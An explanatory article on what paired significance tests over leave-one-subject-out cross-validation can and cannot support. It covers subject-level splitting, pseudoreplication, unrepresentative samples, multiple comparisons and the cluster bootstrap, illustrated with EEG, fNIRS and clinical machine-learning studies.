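# Paired significance tests on leave-one-subject-out cross-validation: what the p-values can and cannot support

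## Leave-one-subject-out cross-validation and the paired t-test

Leave-one-subject-out cross-validation (LOSO) estimates how well a machine-learning model will work on people whose data it was not trained on. A researcher trains a model on the recordings from everyone except one person, scores it on that person's recordings, and repeats this for each person. The method is common when a modest number of people each supply many recordings, as with wearable sensors, medical imaging and electroencephalography (EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp). Each person counts as one subject, however many recordings they supply. In some studies the subjects are patients or animals.

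LOSO produces one score per subject, which makes it easy to compare two conditions, such as two algorithms, two kinds of input, or a model before and after fine-tuning. Running the whole procedure under each condition gives every subject two scores and a difference between them. The paired t-test computes a p-value from these differences, and researchers usually claim that one condition beats the other if the p-value is below 0.05. The test relies on several assumptions about the differences, and LOSO does not guarantee that all of them hold.

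### Splitting by subject

In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher splits the recordings at random into several parts, trains on all but one, tests on the remaining one, and repeats this until each part has served as the test set. This causes trouble with data from people, because nearly every test recording has others from the same person in the training data. Recordings of the same person share anatomy, habits of movement and often the fit of the equipment, so they resemble each other more than recordings of different people do.

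*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) uses an example with four people to show how the choice of split affects accuracy. Two healthy people walk at a steady 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2, and a model has to diagnose the disease from walking speed. When each person is left out in turn, the model misclassifies the slow healthy walker and the fast patient, so its accuracy is roughly 50%. If ten recordings per person are split at random instead, the training data for a test recording at 0.4 metres per second include other recordings at exactly that speed, all labelled "healthy". Accuracy rises to 100% because the model recognises each person by their speed, without having learned anything usable about Parkinson's.

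*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, gives a larger version of this example. It has 30 subjects, 15 in each of two classes, with 20 EEG epochs (short stretches of signal) per subject. Splitting the 600 epochs at random into ten parts gives an accuracy of 97.0% (18 errors), while LOSO gives 71.0% (426 correct epochs). Baygin and colleagues set these counts by hand for teaching, so the 26-point gap illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate its size in practice.

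Real recordings also show a gap between random splits and splits by subject. Saeb and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise six everyday activities from the smartphone motion data of 30 people. With a random split, the error was about 2%, whether they used two people or thirty. With a split by subject, it ranged from 27% with two people down to about 7% in the most favourable set-up. Everyone in the data set both sat and walked, so recognising the person does not by itself reveal the label. Training on a sample of how that particular person walks is evidently enough to lower the error. In Ergezer (2026), *Temporal Context and Architecture*, the task was to tell from EEG which of three films a person was watching, or whether the person was resting. One model, a sequence network named S5, reached 94.4% on 32-second segments when the same people appeared in training and test data, but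 55.9% under LOSO.

To test which split gave the more accurate estimate of error, Saeb and colleagues also ran a simulation and compared each estimate with the error on fresh simulated subjects. The split by subject gave an estimate close to the true error, while the random split gave one far below it. They then reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones and wearable sensors. About 45% had split by recording, and these reported a median error of 5.6%, against 13.0% for papers that had split by subject. The two groups of papers tackled different problems, so the split may not account for the whole difference.

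The proposal's own reviewers disputed it, and *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) sets out the disagreement. Max Little argued that if each person's recordings cluster around that person's own values, holding out a person forces the training and test data to come from different distributions, so the resulting error estimate is not consistent. He added that splitting by subject does not remove other confounds. If all the healthy subjects are younger than the patients, a model can diagnose by age and still perform well under LOSO. Gaël Varoquaux replied that the model's intended use should determine how it is tested. A model for new patients should be tested on new people, while a model that will follow known patients over time should be tested on their later measurements.

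Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, give this a formal basis. They prove that cross-validation is unbiased, for any measure of error, when a test recording and its training set have the same joint distribution as a future recording and that training set. By this criterion, the mismatch that Little describes is not a defect if the model is meant for new patients, because they will differ from the training subjects in the same way. His age example still holds, because LOSO removes only the advantage of having trained on the same person's recordings. The model can still use any shortcut that carries over from one person to the next.

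### The procedure

For $n$ subjects, LOSO runs as follows.

1. Collect all the recordings of subject $i$ into a set $D_i$, and put that set aside.
2. Apply the learning procedure to the recordings of the other $n-1$ subjects. The learning procedure is the whole recipe that turns training data into a model, including any rescaling of signals or selection of features that draws on the data.
3. Let the resulting model predict every recording in $D_i$, and reduce the predictions to one score $a_i$, such as the percentage correct.
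4. Do this for $i = 1, \dots, n$.

Each round is called a fold. *Comparative evaluation of state-of-the-art algorithms for SSVEP-based BCIs* (Oikonomou, Liaros and colleagues, 2016) gives the counts for a study in which 11 subjects looked at flickering lights while wearing EEG electrodes. If each subject completes $N_t$ trials, every fold has $10N_t$ trials for training and $N_t$ for testing. *A HamNoSys-Guided Dataset and Baselines for Fine-Grained Isolated Handshape Recognition* (2026) uses photographs of sign-language handshapes from 15 participants, which gives 15 folds. In each fold, 85% of the other 14 people's images are used to fit the model and 15% to make decisions during training, such as which saved version of the model to keep. The held-out person's images are used for neither, because choosing a model by its held-out scores would bias the estimate.

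LOSO yields $n$ models, each trained on $n-1$ subjects, and any two of them share $n-2$ training subjects. With ten subjects, each model is trained on nine, and any two models share eight. This overlap is one reason the scores of different subjects may be correlated.

The final accuracy can be averaged over recordings or over subjects, and the two results can differ. Suppose one subject has 900 recordings, with 90% correct, and another has 100, with 50% correct. Pooling all the recordings gives 86%, while averaging the two subjects' scores gives 70%. Baygin and colleagues treat the first as an estimate of performance on a random recording and the second as an estimate of performance on a random person. The paired t-test corresponds to the average over subjects, since it uses one score per subject and weights them equally. When a study has several scores per person, it must first reduce them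 to one. *ERP-XTTN* (2026), which evaluates a neural network on brain responses to events, repeats the training with five random seeds and averages the scores within each subject before making any comparisons.

### From scores to a t statistic

To compare two conditions, a researcher runs LOSO under both with the same folds, so that each person faces two models trained on the same other people. The per-subject difference is then

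$$d_i = a_i^{(1)} - a_i^{(2)},$$

the held-out subject's score under one condition minus the same subject's score under the other. *Decoding Imagined Speech* (2026), a comparison of methods for reading silently spoken words from EEG, uses this definition after averaging the trials within each subject, though its folds hold out several people at a time.

Working with differences helps because some people are harder to predict than others. In the constructed scenario with 30 subjects, LOSO accuracy ranges from 50% to 95% across subjects, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. A subject who is hard to predict under one condition is usually hard to predict under the other, and subtraction cancels the part that the two scores share. If $r$ is the correlation between a person's two scores and both conditions have standard deviation $\sigma$, the differences have standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$.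 For $\sigma = 11$, this is 4.9 points when $r = 0.9$ but 15.6 points when $r = 0$, which would make an improvement of a few points much harder to detect.

Pairing also means that both models are compared on the same people. Ergezer ran 60 folds for the S5 model but only 20 for EEGXF, a Transformer-based network. Averaged over all the folds each model completed, S5 scored 55.9% and EEGXF 48.4%, a gap of 7.5 points. On the 20 folds that both completed, the gap was 10.6 points.

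The t statistic sets the average difference against its own uncertainty:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2 .$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences, and $s/\sqrt{n}$, the standard error, estimates how much $\bar d$ would vary from one study of $n$ independent subjects to the next. If the differences are independent draws from one normal distribution with mean zero, $t$ follows Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. That distribution resembles the normal curve but has heavier tails because $s$ is itself an estimate.

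An invented data set will serve as the example from here on. Ten subjects go through LOSO under an old and a new condition, and the differences in accuracy, new minus old, are these:

| Subject | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ (percentage points) | +6 | +1 | +4 | −2 | +7 | +3 | 0 | +5 | −1 | +4 |

Seven subjects improve, two get worse and one stays the same. The differences add up to 27, so the mean is 2.7 points. The squared deviations from that mean add up to 84.1; dividing by 9 and taking the square root gives $s = 3.06$. The standard error is $3.06/\sqrt{10} = 0.97$, and $t = 2.7/0.97 = 2.79$ with 9 degrees of freedom. The two-sided p-value, which covers differences in either direction, is about 0.02.

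Ergezer made the same calculation on real data. Over the 20 matched folds, the differences had a mean of 10.6 points and a standard deviation of 15.1, which gave $t = 3.13$ with 19 degrees of freedom and $p = 0.0055$. He took this as evidence that S5 generalises better across people. Other papers, including *Decoding Imagined Speech* and *ERP-XTTN*, prefer the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences and does not need them to be normally distributed. The Wilcoxon test uses the same per-subject differences and also treats them as independent.

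### What the numbers mean

The p-value is the probability of a t statistic at least as far from zero as the observed one, if the true mean difference were zero and every other assumption of the test were correct. In the example, about 2% of such studies would give a $t$ above 2.79 or below −2.79. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value tests all the assumptions at once, including the assumption that nobody chose the analysis for its result. A small p-value means that the data would be unusual if all the assumptions held, but it does not show which assumption, if any, is wrong.

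Researchers commonly call a result significant when $p$ is at or below 0.05, a cut-off they are supposed to fix in advance. The false positive rate is how often a test gives a significant result when no difference exists. With this cut-off it is 5% if the test's assumptions hold. If they fail, the true rate can be higher or lower, and readers cannot tell this from the p-value. The rate describes how the test performs over many studies, not the chance that any single finding is wrong.

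Power is the probability that the test detects a true difference of a given size. It depends on that size, the spread of the differences and the number of subjects. With ten independent subjects and a standard deviation of 3 points, the t-test detects a true mean improvement of 3 points about 80% of the time, and one of 1.5 points about 29% of the time.

A 95% confidence interval contains every value of the true mean difference that the test would not reject at the 0.05 cut-off. Its limits are the observed mean difference plus or minus the standard error times the critical value of the t distribution, which is 2.26 for 9 degrees of freedom. The example gives $2.7 \pm 2.19$, or about 0.5 to 4.9 points. Testing the data against a true improvement of 1 point, which is inside the interval, gives $p \approx 0.11$, while testing against 5 points, just outside it, gives $p \approx 0.04$. The 95%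 is the proportion of such intervals that contain the true value over many studies that meet the assumptions, while any one interval either contains it or does not.

The calculation of a p-value assumes that the two conditions perform equally well and that chance alone is at work, so a p-value of 0.02 does not mean that either assumption has a 2% probability of being true. For the same reason, 0.02 is not the researcher's chance of being wrong in announcing an improvement. The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the improvement, since a trivial gain can have a tiny p-value if the study is large enough. It is a poor guide to replication as well. Greenland and colleagues point out that even if the true effect were exactly as large as the observed one, an identical study would have an even chance of producing a larger p-value.

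Statistical training only partly prevents these misreadings. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 surveys with more than 15,000 participants in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, and found such errors in every group, including teachers of methodology. In one survey, only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered both whether a significant result proves a hypothesis and whether it gives the hypothesis's probability.

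The mean gain across the ten invented subjects is significant by the usual standard, because $p$ is below 0.05 and the interval lies wholly above zero. A researcher would report a mean gain of 2.7 points, with $t(9) = 2.79$ and $p = 0.02$, and conclude that "performance improved significantly".

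## What the p-value is taken to show

A researcher who moves from "$p = 0.02$ over ten held-out subjects" to "performance improved" relies on several premises, and papers seldom state them all. Written out, the argument needs these five:

1. Each subject supplies one observation, the per-subject difference $d$.
2. The subjects are a random sample of the population that the conclusion names.
3. With this number of subjects, the t statistic follows the t distribution closely enough when the true mean difference is zero.
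4. The folds are independent, so one subject's deviation from the true mean difference gives no information about another's.
5. The researcher fixed the comparison before seeing the scores.

If all five hold, the false positive rate is 5%, as intended. The researcher has a p-value below 0.05 and concludes that performance changed.

Published studies differ in which premises they meet. *MtReNIRS* (2026), which evaluates a model for near-infrared brain recordings, meets premise 1 by averaging 50 repeated scores within each subject before summarizing across subjects. *On decoding of rapid motor imagery in a diverse population* instead runs a t-test over recording sessions, although it groups the sessions by person when it splits the data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which compares large pretrained EEG models, justifies using a paired test despite overlapping training sets across folds by noting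 that every model is tested on the same held-out subjects. That is a good reason to pair the two scores within a fold, but it does not establish premise 4, which concerns the relation between different folds.

### Who the subjects stand for

Premise 2 is the one these studies most clearly fail to meet, because researchers rarely draw subjects at random from the population they have in mind. They usually use a convenience sample of whoever answers an advertisement.

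In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) investigated whether brain signals could replace the explicit ratings that people give when they help train an AI agent. They recruited 25 people aged 19 to 27, who watched or steered an agent that moved a block with a robot arm, landed a spacecraft or played Flappy Bird, while a headband recorded blood flow at the front of the brain. The headband used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines infrared light through the forehead. They then used models to estimate from these signals how well the agent was doing. All the recordings came from one type of device. According to *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), recruitment flyers went out "in a university setting and online".

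Other studies recruit similarly. Hassan, Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *MAESTRO*, recorded 16 native English speakers aged 18 to 30 in one quiet room. Their models predict which of four voices a listener is attending to. The long-term goal is better hearing aids, but most people who wear hearing aids are far older than these participants. Sharma, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Search Intent Recognition using EEG and Eye Tracking*, had 15 volunteers aged 20 to 35 look for tools in computer-generated workshop scenes. They have industrial workers in mind and acknowledge a gap between the laboratory and the real world.

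The t-test requires only that the differences be independent draws from some distribution, and recruitment determines which population that distribution describes. Suppose the ten invented subjects are all students, and that students truly gain 2.7 points on average. If half of the intended users are students and the other half are older people who lose 3 points on average, the average user loses 0.15 points. Recruiting another hundred students would narrow the confidence interval around 2.7 but would not bring the estimate closer to the average for all users.

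Using a single laboratory or device causes a related problem, because every subject shares its peculiarities. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true mean gain from one laboratory to another, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the differences between subjects within a laboratory. As an estimate of the gain in laboratories generally, the average of $n$ subjects from one laboratory has variance

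$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The usual standard error, 0.97 points in the running example, estimates only the second term. If $\tau$ were 1 point, the full standard error would be $\sqrt{1 + 0.93} = 1.39$, and dividing the mean gain by it would give 1.94 instead of 2.79. With 100 subjects from the same laboratory, the full standard error would still be about 1.05. A researcher cannot estimate $\tau$ from one laboratory's data, however many subjects the data include.

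A convenience sample can still be good enough. If age lowered accuracy equally under both conditions, for example, the difference between conditions would carry over to older people even though the accuracy would not. But showing that age has this effect requires separate evidence about ageing and brain signals. Without it, the p-value supports a conclusion only about people like those who took part, measured in the same way.

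### Four claims about performance

Even for a fixed population, "performance" can mean several things. Let $\hat f_{-i}$ be the model trained without subject $i$, and $\hat f$ the final model, trained on all $n$ subjects. Let $R(f)$ be the average error of a model $f$ on new subjects from the sampled population, and $R'(f)$ the same for people from another population.

| What the claim is about | Quantity |
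|---|---|
| The models trained in this run, on new subjects (k-fold test error) | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R(\hat f_{-i})$ |
| The final model, trained on everyone | $R(\hat f)$ |
| The learning procedure on a fresh sample of subjects (expected test error) | $\mathbb{E}[R(\hat f)]$ |
| Another population | $R'(\hat f)$ |

When a researcher compares two conditions, each claim is about the difference between two such quantities.

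In the running example, LOSO produces ten models under each condition. The k-fold test error is the average error that each condition's ten models, held fixed, would make on new people. A claim about the final model concerns two further models, one per condition, each trained on all ten subjects. LOSO never scores these because no subjects are left to test them on. The expected test error is an average over many imagined repetitions of the study, in which other researchers recruit ten new subjects and train under both conditions. Its uncertainty therefore includes the chance variation in who is in the training data, which the k-fold test error treats as fixed.

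Someone who wants to use a model needs to know how the final model performs, whereas someone recommending a method to others needs its expected test error. Ergezer's conclusion that the S5 architecture is "superior" across people is a claim about expected test error, since other researchers would train S5 on their own subjects. Fewer people are interested in the k-fold test error itself, but it is the quantity for which a simple standard error has been proved to be valid in some cases. A claim about another population needs evidence from that population, or a reason to think it does not differ in relevant ways.

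### What cross-validation estimates

LOSO never scores the final model, so it is unclear whether the average LOSO score describes that model or the learning procedure. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) settled this for linear regression in *Cross-validation*. They assume that $y_i = x_i^\top\theta + \varepsilon_i$, where $y_i$ is the outcome for case $i$, $x_i$ contains its features, $\theta$ contains the true coefficients, and the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent normal noise with constant variance. They estimate the coefficients $\hat\theta$ by ordinary least squares and measure error as the squared difference between prediction and outcome.

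The proof treats the features as fixed and has three steps.

1. The final model's error on new cases depends on the outcomes only through $\hat\theta$.
2. The cross-validation estimate depends on the outcomes only through the residuals, the gaps between the outcomes and the final model's fitted values. To see this, add $x_i^\top\kappa$ to every outcome, for any fixed vector $\kappa$. Every model trained during cross-validation then has its coefficients shifted by $\kappa$, so each prediction moves exactly as far as the outcome it is compared with, and no held-out error changes. Choosing $\kappa = -\hat\theta$ turns the outcomes into the residuals.
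3. In this setting $\hat\theta$ and the residuals are independent, which is a classical result.

The cross-validation estimate is therefore independent of the final model's error, given the features. Bates and colleagues restate this with two data sets that have the same features but different noise. Cross-validation on the second data set is just as informative about the model trained on the first as cross-validation on the first is.

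To compare the possible targets, let $\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}$ be the cross-validation estimate and $R_X$ the average error of models trained on data sets with the same features $X$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{\mathrm{Err}} - R(\hat f))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{\mathrm{Err}} - R_X)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R(\hat f)\mid X)\big].$$

The last term cannot be negative, so the estimate is at least as close to $R_X$ as to the final model's error. A further theorem links $R_X$ to the expected test error, assuming that the features are normally distributed and that their number grows in proportion to the number of cases. Under these assumptions, the part of the variance in the final model's error that comes from the noise shrinks like $1/n$, while the part that comes from the features shrinks like $1/n^2$. $R_X$ is therefore almost equal to the expected test error, and cross-validation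 estimates the expected test error better than it estimates the final model's error. The results apply to leave-one-out cross-validation and to versions with larger folds.

Cross-validation still gives some information about the final model, because it estimates the average error across possible training samples. In this setting, it can't show whether this particular sample produced a model with lower error than average. The distinction between the model's own error and the average matters less when the number of features is fixed and the data set is very large, but a neural network trained on nine people is far from that situation.

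It is uncertain how far the result extends to LOSO. The proof assumes that noise is independent from case to case, which is usually false for recordings from one person. It also does not cover neural networks, classification accuracy, or the difference in error between two procedures. Even so, the result means that one cannot assume in general that a LOSO average describes the particular model a team is about to release. Bates and colleagues also found that the usual confidence intervals around a cross-validation estimate can be much too narrow, because the folds are correlated.

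### Three kinds of comparison

A subject's score depends on the person, the other people in the training data, the randomness of training (such as the network's starting weights) and the recordings used for the test. Subtracting one score from another removes only the factors that affect both equally, and which factors those are depends on the kind of study.

*Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) shows how to separate two of these influences. The study adapts a model trained on hospital ultrasound scans to a cheap handheld probe. For each of 18 held-out patients, it fine-tunes fresh copies of the model on 2, 4, 8, 16 or 27 other patients, with five random draws at each size. At the smaller sizes, results differ between draws because of both the choice of patients and the randomness of training. At 27, every draw contains the entire pool, so any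 spread comes from the randomness of training alone.

**One trained model in two recording conditions.** Ergezer trained models on EEG sampled 250 times a second and tested them, without retraining, on the same signals reduced to 64 samples a second. S5's score fell from 53.1% to 34.4%, while EEGXF's fell only from 40.9% to 40.7%. Each pair of scores comes from the same model, people and underlying recordings, so much of the variation cancels when the two scores are compared. But a particular trained model may be unusually sensitive or robust to the change, and that effect doesn't cancel. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence about the models trained in that run. A claim that S5 as a learning procedure is sensitive to the sampling rate would call for results from S5 models trained on other samples of people too.

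If the two conditions use different recordings, the choice of recordings also matters. Hassan and colleagues scored each fold's model at several levels of background noise. Accuracy from EEG alone was about 54% at both the noisiest and the quietest levels but dropped to 42.7% at one level in between. All 16 listeners had heard the same 20 test passages, and only three of those passages had that level of noise. Hassan and colleagues therefore treat the 16 scores as repeated measurements of three passages. The drop might well be significant in a t-test over the listeners, but it could still be due to the three passages rather than the noise.

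When one procedure is trained on two kinds of input, such as EEG alone and EEG with eye movements, each input needs its own training run. If the folds match, subtracting one score from the other cancels the effects of the held-out person's difficulty and of good training subjects, as far as both inputs share those effects. It does not cancel the randomness of training, which differs between runs. Hassan and colleagues trained once per fold for each input, so every difference includes this randomness. Averaging over several runs would reduce it.

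The training subjects may also suit one input better than the other. If the people in a study have unusually regular eye movements, the model that uses eye movements may gain in nearly every fold, because the folds share almost all their training subjects. Matching the folds does not remove this advantage. The same problem can arise when comparing two algorithms.

To compare a model before and after calibration, the researcher trains it on everyone else, fine-tunes it on part of the held-out person's data and tests it on the rest. Both scores start from the same trained model, so much of the luck in the original training cancels, along with the difficulty of the person. The choice of calibration data and the randomness of fine-tuning still affect the comparison. The conclusion about the calibrated model applies to new users who first supply some labelled data, not to those who supply none.

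Differences between recordings also cancel only if both versions are tested on the same data. Romani, Paissan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explicit Modelling of Subject Dependency in BCI Decoding*, where models had to recognise 22 people's EEG responses to flashing targets. They split each held-out person's two sessions in time, using half of each for calibration and half for testing, and kept the test set the same size throughout. One network's score rose from 0.609 without calibration to 0.689 with four batches of calibration data, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They ran no significance test. *EEG-Based Recognition of Self-Imagined Emotions Using Multi-Domain Features and Subject-Specific Calibration* uses 25%, 50% or 75% of the target person's data for retraining, which leaves at most 75%, 50% or 25% for testing. Unless the study uses the same test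 set for all three amounts, differences in their scores may partly reflect differences in the test data.

### The fNIRS gains from calibration

The study of neural feedback by Santaniello and colleagues belongs to the calibration type. According to its abstract, fine-tuning raised average F1 scores by 17% for models classifying agent behaviour as good or poor, and by 41% for models classifying it into three levels. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects.

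The study splits its data in several ways, and each supports a different claim. The headline F1 scores of 0.67 for two levels and 0.46 for three come from "multi-subject" models, which train and test on different data from the same people. To test the models on new people, Santaniello and colleagues held out one participant, or sometimes two. Averaged over the six combinations of task and role (watching or steering), F1 was 0.49 for two levels and 0.29 for three, below the chance levels they report, 0.50 and 0.33. Fine-tuning on 20% of the held-out participant's data raised the averages to 0.55 and 0.41.

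The reported gains are therefore relative. The absolute gains are about 6 and 12 points, from just below chance to somewhat above it. Weighting the six combinations equally gives relative gains of 13% and 42%. The difference between 13% and the reported 17% is too large to come from rounding, so the original calculation presumably averaged differently.

Santaniello and colleagues report no significance test for these gains, and their results table gives no scores for individual participants. Fine-tuning raised the average in all six combinations at both levels of detail. This is encouraging, but the twelve gains are not independent, because each participant took part in three or four of the combinations.

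Each combination had at least ten participants, so a paired t-test within a single combination would have been possible. With ten people, an average gain of 6 points reaches $p < 0.05$ only if the standard deviation of the individual gains is below about 8.4 points. Readers cannot tell from the published averages whether it was.

Two details of the split would also need checking. The fine-tuned models were tested on the 80% of a participant's data left over from calibration, and Santaniello and colleagues do not state whether the uncalibrated models were tested on the same data. The models worked on windows that were generally 5 to 7 seconds long and began every 1 or 2 seconds, so neighbouring windows shared most of their signal. If neighbours landed on opposite sides of the split, the calibration data would have included some of the signal used in the test. Romani and colleagues largely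 avoid this by dividing the data in time, and *EEG imagined speech neuro-signal preprocessing and deep learning classification*, which also calibrates on 20% of the held-out person's data, uses a windowing scheme designed to prevent it.

### Two studies that ran the paired t-test

Sharma and colleagues compared kinds of input to models that had to tell whether a person was searching for a tool or just looking around, holding out each of their 15 volunteers in turn. Accuracy was 84.5% with EEG and eye movements together and 81.3% with EEG alone, and the paired t-test gave $p = 0.02$. In the running example, a researcher would announce an improvement with about the same p-value. Sharma and colleagues did not, because they had compared three ways of combining the inputs with EEG alone. They therefore divided the 0.05 cut-off by three, and 0.02 is above the resulting 0.0167. Whether a p-value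 of 0.02 counts as significant thus depends on how many comparisons the researcher made. The evidence fell short of the stricter cut-off, but this result does not show that eye movements add nothing.

Hassan and colleagues compared 11 combinations of inputs with EEG alone at five recording lengths. Of the resulting 55 paired t-tests under LOSO, 16 were significant at the 0.05 level. The researchers do not mention correcting for multiple comparisons. If no combination had helped and the tests' other assumptions all held, we would expect about three significant results. The extra inputs therefore probably help in some form, but the count is hard to interpret because the tests share listeners and models. The largest gain over EEG alone was 10.8 points, from all the inputs together on 5-second recordings.

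They also report that the best combination containing EEG beat EEG alone in 75 of 80 cases, where a case is one listener at one recording length, and suggest that the extra inputs benefit nearly everyone. However, they picked the best of seven combinations separately for each case, after seeing the test scores. If EEG alone and the seven combinations were all equally good and their scores varied independently, the best combination would still beat EEG alone in 70 of the 80 cases on average. The result is therefore weak evidence that nearly everyone benefits.

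### How much changed, and for whom

Even a sound test of the mean does not show whether most people benefit or whether the gain is large enough to matter. Oh (2026), in *Position*, makes a similar complaint about public benchmarks, where a better average score is often mistaken for general superiority. Oh checked whether the leading model's advantage was large relative to its spread across tasks, whether the model won on more than 60% of tasks, and whether it would still lead if a fifth of the tasks were removed. At least one check failed in more than half of the comparisons between top models on ten benchmarks.

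The same checks work with subjects in place of tasks. In the running example, the mean gain is 0.88 standard deviations, seven of the ten subjects improve, and the mean gain disappears only if the six subjects who gained most are removed. All three results are well above Oh's thresholds.

Ghaffar, Ertunç and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Temporal and Cepstral Hemodynamic Intelligence*, report an improvement that was consistent across participants but small. They used LOSO on fNIRS recordings from 29 people to compare two ways of combining signal features. Their new method was more accurate than simple concatenation for every participant, and the difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the individual gains ranged from 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, and mean accuracy rose from 95.2% to 95.6%.

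## What counts as one observation

The premise that each subject supplies one observation fails if a researcher enters every recording or training run as a separate observation. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering and computing students, calls this mistake pseudoreplication, which means counting dependent observations as if they were independent. In a test on people, the guide counts each person as one unit, however many events that person generates.

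### Recordings from the same person

Suppose that $n$ subjects have $m$ recordings each, and let $d_{ij}$ be the difference between the two conditions on recording $j$ of subject $i$. These differences have variance $\sigma^2$. Two recordings of the same subject have correlation $r$, and recordings of different subjects have none. A subject's $m$ differences then add up to a total with variance $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of that subject's average, and averaging over $n$ subjects gives

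$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\,\big[1+(m-1)r\big].$$

The factor in brackets, called the design effect, would equal 1 if the recordings were independent. *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (2020) credits it to the statistician Leslie Kish.

With $m = 100$ and $r = 0.05$, a correlation too weak to see in a plot, the factor is $1 + 99 \times 0.05 = 5.95$, so the true standard error is $\sqrt{5.95} = 2.44$ times the one that treats recordings as independent. With ten subjects, the 1,000 recordings carry about as much information as 168 independent ones. A result now passes the 0.05 cut-off if it is at least 0.80 true standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, and chance alone produces such a result about 42% of the time. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) reports a rate of 70 to 80% in a simulation with stronger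 resemblance within people. Collecting more recordings from the same people makes this worse, because the number entered in the test keeps growing while the information can never exceed that of $n/r = 200$ independent recordings.

In the running example, suppose each of the ten subjects has 100 recordings, and the old and new models disagree on only 33 of the 1,000, the fewest that could produce the differences in the table. The new model is right on 30 of them and the old model on 3. A t-test over recordings gives a standard error of 0.57 points, $t = 4.75$ and a p-value of about 0.000002, whereas the per-subject test gave $t = 2.79$ and $p = 0.02$. A within-subject correlation of 0.02 is enough to cause this discrepancy. If the models had disagreed on about 95 recordings, with the extra disagreements cancelling out within each subject, the two standard errors would have been nearly equal.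 The number of recordings alone therefore doesn't determine how much a t-test over recordings understates the standard error.

The relevant $r$ is the correlation between differences, not between scores. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which compares ways of giving feedback on code, defines it as the share of the variance in paired differences that lies between tasks. Subtraction cancels each person's general difficulty and leaves the variation in how much people gain, so $r$ may be small.

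A small $r$ still matters if $m$ is large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares language models on 12,032 exam questions from 14 academic fields, or about 860 questions per field. With that many questions per field, a correlation of 0.001 would nearly double the variance. Accounting for the grouping by field changed the conclusions of three comparisons between neighbouring models in the top ten.

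The per-subject t-test avoids this problem without requiring the researcher to know $r$. A subject's average difference has variance $r\sigma^2 + (1-r)\sigma^2/m$, which includes both the real variation in gains between subjects and the noise from having only $m$ recordings per subject. Because $s^2$ is computed from the spread of these averages across subjects, it estimates this variance directly.

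The per-subject test also uses the right degrees of freedom. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) found that when each person has written several texts, formula-based confidence intervals for a text classifier's accuracy were accurate only if they adjusted both the effective number of texts and the degrees of freedom. For ten subjects, adjusting the degrees of freedom raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.26.

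### Resampling whole subjects

A researcher can also use every recording while still treating each subject as one observation. The paired cluster bootstrap does this by resampling the subjects in the study.

1. Run LOSO under both conditions and save the prediction for every held-out recording.
2. Draw $n$ subjects at random with replacement. A subject drawn twice counts twice, with all their recordings, and a subject not drawn is left out.
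3. Compute the score under each condition from the drawn subjects' recordings, and subtract. Using the same draw for both conditions keeps the comparison paired.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting differences form a confidence interval.

Step 2 has to sample people rather than individual recordings. Sampling individual recordings breaks up the groups of similar recordings, and in Alve's simulation it did no better than treating all recordings as independent.

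The method is most useful for scores that are not simple averages, such as the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive recording above a random negative one. It is 0.5 at chance and 1 for a perfect ranking.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, used the cluster bootstrap in an audit of how Parkinson's disease models are tested. One of their data sets has 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of them with the disease. They evaluated the same kind of model twice, once splitting the recordings at random and once keeping each person's recordings together, so every recording had a held-out prediction under both schemes. The AUC was 0.892 with the random split and 0.693 with the split by subject. Resampling the 32 people 2,000 times gave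 a difference of 0.200, with a 95% interval from 0.087 to 0.330. The interval is wide because there are only 32 people, eight of them healthy.

With few subjects, bootstrap intervals are somewhat too narrow. For the ten invented subjects, the bootstrap gives a standard error of 0.92 points instead of 0.97, because it in effect divides the sum of squared deviations by 10 rather than 9. It also doesn't account for the heavy tails of the t distribution. Its interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.5 points, while the t-test's runs from 0.5 to 4.9.

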